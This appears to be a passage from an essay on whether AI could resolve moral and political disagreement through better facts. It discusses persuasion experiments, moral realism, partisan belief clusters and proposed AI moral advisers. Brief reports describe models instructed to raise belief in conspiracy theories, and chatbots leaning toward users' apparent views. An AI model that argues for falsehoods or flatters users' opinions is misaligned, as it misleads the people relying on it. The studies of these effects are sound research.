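Republicans who saw no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, although most people had no strong opinion about its politics. The warnings largely removed this difference by making both sides suspicious. They also made ChatGPT less persuasive to both parties, with no clear difference between the two. Because the warnings told Democrats and Republicans opposite things about the same model, people can evidently be led to see a chatbot as biased against them whatever its actual slant.

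Discounting a source after hearing that it favors the other side isn't necessarily biased. But the people who saw the strongest warning also wrote longer replies and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret as a sign of partisan motivated reasoning. Still, people who had just read that the model was biased against them changed their views almost three quarters as much as those who had not.

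A single warning in a survey may also understate the effect of years of criticism from politicians people trust. If chatbots became as closely tied to one party as some news channels are, many people might avoid them. An experiment that requires everyone to talk to the chatbot could not detect that.

### Why persuasion is not evidence of truth

An AI's success at changing minds is evidence that its claims are true only if true claims persuade people more often than false ones. Suppose an AI convinces 40% of listeners whether its position is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so its success in convincing someone is no evidence about who is right.

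Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy found the AI more informative, and afterwards trusted AI more, than people who heard the case against it.

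Listeners also seem to be poor judges of accuracy. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was barely related to whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with opinion change as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them.

The truth had some advantages in the conspiracy experiments. Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory than when it argued for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of a misleading conversation. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them at all. The developers who train a model and the people who write its instructions can therefore do a lot to keep it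 honest, but users usually cannot see those instructions.

Requiring accuracy would help less where the evidence is mixed. An AI could argue that executions deter murder by accurately describing many studies that found a deterrent effect, or argue the opposite by accurately describing others. A person who heard only one of these arguments might be persuaded without being told anything false, even though the National Research Council found that none of this research could answer the question.

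## Which moral disputes could an AI settle with better facts?

Suppose that an AI knew far more than any person about the effects of executions, minimum wages and immigration, and reported what it knew honestly. It might seem that such an AI could settle the moral disputes in which people cite those effects. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The parties reach different moral verdicts because they hold different beliefs about the facts.
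2. The AI knows those facts.
3. The AI's answers do not depend on anyone's values.
4. The parties accept the answers.
5. Their verdicts then change, so that they agree.

All five conditions have to hold in the same dispute. If each held independently in four out of five disputes, all five would hold in only about a third of them.

### How the premises fare

Some disputes come partly from different beliefs about the facts, and the one over the American estate tax seems to be an example. The death penalty dispute is different, since most people on both sides told Ellsworth and Ross they would keep their position even if they were wrong about deterrence.

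An AI also can't settle a factual question that the available evidence leaves open, such as whether executions deter murder. A very capable AI might design a better study or find records that researchers overlooked. But if the existing figures fit several answers equally well, analyzing them more cleverly will not show which is right.

An AI's answers can also depend on values, as they did for the AI agents with opposing beliefs about immigration. Even a chatbot with no assigned belief may lean toward what its user seems to think.

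People accept corrections from an AI more readily than the theory of identity-protective cognition would suggest, though they usually correct their beliefs only partly. The evidence that they then change their moral verdicts is weaker, especially in studies of immigration. Even if their verdicts change, they may still disagree. If a supporter and an opponent of a policy each rely on a different mistake, correcting both could make them swap sides.

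### A toy model

A simple model helps explain why the same correction can reverse one person's verdict and leave another's alone. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose that a person supports a policy if

m + b > 0

where m is how right the policy seems in itself and b is the net benefit the person expects from it. A negative m means that the policy seems wrong, and a negative b means that the person expects it to do more harm than good. Three people now learn that the policy has no net effect, so that b becomes 0:

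| Person | m | b before | m + b before | m + b after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed supporter | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Still supports it |
| Reluctant supporter | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | Now opposes it |
| Committed opponent | −3 | −2 | −5 | −3 | Still opposes it |

Only the reluctant supporter changes sides. The committed supporter and the committed opponent now agree about the policy's effects but still disagree about the policy, as Stevenson thought could happen.

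In this model, learning that b is 0 reverses a person's verdict only if m and b have opposite signs and b is larger in size. If the signs were unrelated, they would be opposite for half of all people. If m and b were also about the same size on average, half of those people, or a quarter of everyone, would change their verdict. But people tend to expect good results from what they think is right, which is called moral coherence. If m and b have the same sign for 80% of people, they have opposite signs for the other 20%, and only about half of those, or 10% of everyone, would change their verdict.

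People also tend to expect several benefits at once. Suppose the reluctant supporter's expected benefit of 2 comes from five separate beliefs, each worth 0.4. An AI would have to disprove three of them before this person changed sides.

Facts can sometimes have more effect than the table suggests. The committed supporter would oppose the policy after learning that it did enough harm, say b = −4. Facts can also change m, as when someone who supports executions as retribution sees evidence that a prisoner is innocent.

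An AI has the best chance of settling disputes in which people want much the same result but disagree about how to get it. Friedman thought the dispute over the minimum wage was of this kind.

### Do factual errors explain moral disagreement?

Philosophers have long argued over how many moral disputes come from factual mistakes, mainly because the answer bears on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Realists who believe people can discover these truths have to explain why whole societies have missed them, and many answer that those societies were wrong about other facts.

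In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) makes the especially strong claim that "agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral questions. In Boyd's theory, goodness consists of the things that meet basic human needs and tend to support one another. On this view, learning what is good is much like social science. It depends on messy historical experiments, and class interests and culture distort it, so we should expect slow progress and wide disagreement.

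Boyd's claim is less helpful to an AI than it sounds. It is most plausible for people who judge policies by their effects on human well-being, but some people think murderers deserve death whatever the effects. Boyd also counts theological questions as nonmoral, and an AI that knew everything scientists could discover might still be unable to say whether God forbids abortion.

Other realists give factual error a smaller or less direct role. David Brink wrote in 1989 that many genuine moral disagreements depend on disagreements about nonmoral facts, but he also blamed a lack of systematic reflection. Railton argued in *Moral realism* (1986) that facts about what is right can help explain what people believe and do. In his theory, a person's good is roughly what they would want for themselves if fully informed, so people who lack information can be wrong about their own good.

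John Doris and Alexandra Plakias doubt that factual error explains enough moral disagreements. Their main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on why some kinds of violence are more common among White people in the American South than in the North. Nisbett and Cohen trace the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many early settlers of the South came from herding societies, where a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen. Doris and Plakias argue that Northerners and Southerners could know all the same facts about an insult and still disagree about whether it justifies violence.

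They offer this conclusion tentatively. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) disputes the idea that honor norms arose as a deterrent, but still finds them deeply different from other moral norms. A realist can also reply that the two groups would agree if they reflected more carefully. That might save realism, but a realist who says this concedes that information alone would not end the disagreement.

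Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that factual error rarely explains the disagreements that should worry moral realists. One reason is that some claims that look factual are really moral. In the 12th century the abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be really human. He was addressing Jews, so he can't have thought that they lacked the intelligence to understand him. He called them inhuman because they denied that Jesus was the son of God, and learning more biology would not have corrected him. Abortion raises a similar problem. An AI could report what scientists know about when a fetus begins to feel pain. But if calling a fetus a "person" partly means that killing it would be wrong, scientific evidence alone cannot show whether it is one.

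Smyth's other reason is that people often think of a factual justification only after they have reached a verdict. Someone who finds cockroaches disgusting may say they should be exterminated because they spread disease, but would probably still want them gone if they didn't. As an illustration, Smyth supposes that intuition produces 75% of moral beliefs and factual beliefs produce the rest. In a random pair of people, there would be a 56% chance that both relied on intuition and only a 6% chance that both relied on facts.

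Even if the 75% is right, these figures understate an AI's prospects, because a dispute can end when only one person changes their mind. In the remaining 38% of pairs, one person relies on facts and may come to agree with the other if those facts turn out to be wrong, but the disagreement will continue if they are right.

### When the moral view came first

The realists' explanation is weaker still if the moral disagreement produced the factual error. A slaveholder might believe that the people he owns could not look after themselves. If he adopted this belief because he already accepted slavery, it can't explain why he accepted slavery, as a realist might claim it does. If someone corrects him, he will probably look for another justification.

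Boyd grants that class interests, rather than facts, shaped much of what psychologists have written about intelligence, and that racist theories about it served to justify the position of Black people in society. A moral realist can still say that self-interest distorted both the slaveholder's morality and his view of the facts. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the errors came from bias rather than ignorance, and the information an AI supplies can directly correct only ignorance. It also raises the question of whether similar pressures produced the realist's own moral views.

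But a belief that began as an excuse can later become a real reason. The slaveholder's grandchildren may learn from their schoolbooks that some people cannot look after themselves, and may accept slavery because of it, even if they own nobody. Correcting that belief could change their verdict, although it would not have changed his. Liu and Ditto's essay experiment showed that a moral argument can change beliefs about deterrence, but not that all existing beliefs about deterrence began that way. An AI's chance of changing a moral verdict depends more on why people hold it now than on how it began.

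### Agreeing with one's party about everything

*What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, by the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, gives partisans a reason to doubt their beliefs before they look at any particular fact. Joshi lists nine claims on subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes, gun control, the minimum wage and policing. Most are about morality or policy, but many depend on contested facts, such as whether a higher minimum wage puts poor people out of work. A person's answer to one seems to have no bearing on the others, yet in a survey of 406 Americans, political identity correlated with the answers to all nine, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.58.

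Joshi compares this with a difficult physics quiz. Physicists would mostly give the same answers because they know the subject, while other people would guess and their answers would scatter. In politics, the answers form two clusters. If one party is right about all nine claims, the other must be wrong about all nine, which is much worse than guessing. Joshi thinks it is hard to explain how millions of people could be so reliably wrong about unrelated subjects. More likely, partisans on both sides have adopted beliefs for reasons unconnected with the truth, or have seen only part of the evidence, so they should become less confident.

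Joshi disputes the idea that factual beliefs cluster by party because one party distrusts experts and so goes wrong on every subject they study. Conservatives are more skeptical about climate science, but Joshi replies that they often agree with economists more than liberals do. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) suggests that people may trust members of their own party because they infer that those members are more likely to be right. This could explain the clusters without motivated reasoning, but both parties can make the same inference, and at least one party is wrong on any claim that divides them.

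In *The Rational Partisan*, Brian Hedden argues that belonging to a cluster should make people more confident. In Hedden's model, some people think independently and do a little better than chance on each question, while others copy all their answers from an opinion leader. If independent thinkers have a 60% chance of being right on each of nine questions, about 1 in 100 will get all nine right and only about 1 in 3,800 will get all nine wrong. The correct set of answers is therefore more common among them than any other set. If there are two clusters, one has probably formed around the truth and the other around a leader. Nearly everyone who is right about everything belongs to a cluster, so belonging to one is a good sign that a person is right.

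The model shows that a cluster can form without irrationality, but actual Democrats and Republicans have less reason to be reassured by it. In this example, only 1% of independent thinkers are right about everything, and a popular leader could attract far more followers than that. Two very large clusters would therefore probably both have formed around leaders. The model also assumes that independent thinkers make unrelated mistakes, but a misleading news report can give thousands of people the same false belief.

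Joshi's argument gives partisans a reason to consult a source outside their party, which could be an AI. It also suggests a rough check for bias in the AI. If the true answers to nine unrelated questions were equally likely to suit either party, the chance that all nine would suit the same party would be 1 in 256. A model whose answers always suited one party would therefore deserve some suspicion. But this pattern would not prove bias, because one party may be wrong more often where the two disagree.

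### Reasons for optimism

An optimist could reply that experiments lasting a few minutes, or even a few months, are too short. Boyd thinks moral knowledge grows through social experiments, and that people could not see how peculiar slavery was until they had lived in the first limited democracies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on agreement because people have reasoned about morality without religion for only a short time. Children can also grow up with a corrected fact before anyone teaches them to associate it with the other side.

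This may well be right, but it is hard to test. Later generations might agree because they have learned more, or because they have conformed to the same new opinion. An AI that a whole generation consulted could lead to either kind of agreement.

Institutions can also act on facts before everyone agrees. If DNA evidence shows that a prisoner is innocent, a court can free him without resolving the dispute over the death penalty. Stockholm began a trial of its congestion charge while most residents opposed it. In cases like these, an AI would have to convince only the officials responsible. But the officials need a goal that the public accepts, such as not punishing the innocent, or else acting on the facts means imposing one side's values on the other.

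The optimist's other reply is that an AI need not change many minds. If 52% of voters support a policy and 48% oppose it, the result changes when 3% of all voters switch from support to opposition. The people to look for are those whose verdict depends on a particular fact, like the reluctant supporter in the toy model. Changing their minds could settle a vote, though most people on both sides would still disagree.

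### AI moral advisers

Some philosophers have proposed AI systems that would help people make moral judgments without ignorance or bias. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) base their proposal on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every nonmoral fact and is impartial, consistent and free of emotion. Their adviser would gather information and tell users which choice best fits their own principles. Someone who cares about animals might ask it where to eat, and a health official might ask which measures would control an epidemic while respecting people's privacy.

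The adviser takes its users' principles as given, within basic limits that a panel of moral experts would set. It tells users what they ought to do if they hold those principles, so a Catholic and a utilitarian could receive opposite but accurate advice about the same case. Giubilini and Savulescu also expect advisers with different moral criteria to gather different facts. This makes sense because people with different values need to know different things, but two users could form true and very different pictures of the same policy.

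Giubilini and Savulescu hope that an AI adviser would do more than apply fixed principles, because surprising advice could make people reconsider their values. A utilitarian who learned that the theory required giving most of their income to charity might give more, or might adopt a less demanding theory. But people who started with different values would not necessarily end up closer together.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose an AI that predicts what a person would judge if they were informed, clear-headed and unbiased. Their example is a surgeon who wakes at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to decide which patient will receive a kidney. The researchers would ask people which features of patients should and should not matter. They would then present pairs of patients in which those features conflict, and train a model to predict each person's choices.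 The model would leave out features that people reject as irrelevant, such as race. If its prediction differed from the surgeon's first thought, the surgeon would have a reason to stop and reflect.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would correct for ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how much their judgments changed. This could identify the people whose verdict depends on a fact, and it could test Boyd's claim by showing whether people's judgments move closer together as they learn more. But they are too optimistic about the evidence. They call Justice Marshall's conjecture about the death penalty confirmed and cite only a 1976 study, although later studies mostly found smaller changes.

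Correcting for bias may be harder in politics than in medicine. In early surveys on kidney allocation, nearly everyone agreed that race and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, so the researchers could remove those influences without imposing their own values. Partisans, by contrast, may not notice that loyalty affects their judgment, and Cusimano and Lombrozo found that some people notice that morality influences their beliefs and approve of it.

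Even in medicine, some disagreement would probably remain. Participants in the same surveys were divided over whether a record of violent crime should count against a patient. An AI could tell them how long each patient would probably live with a new kidney and how likely each was to commit another crime, but they would still have to decide whether someone who has committed a violent crime should wait longer for treatment.
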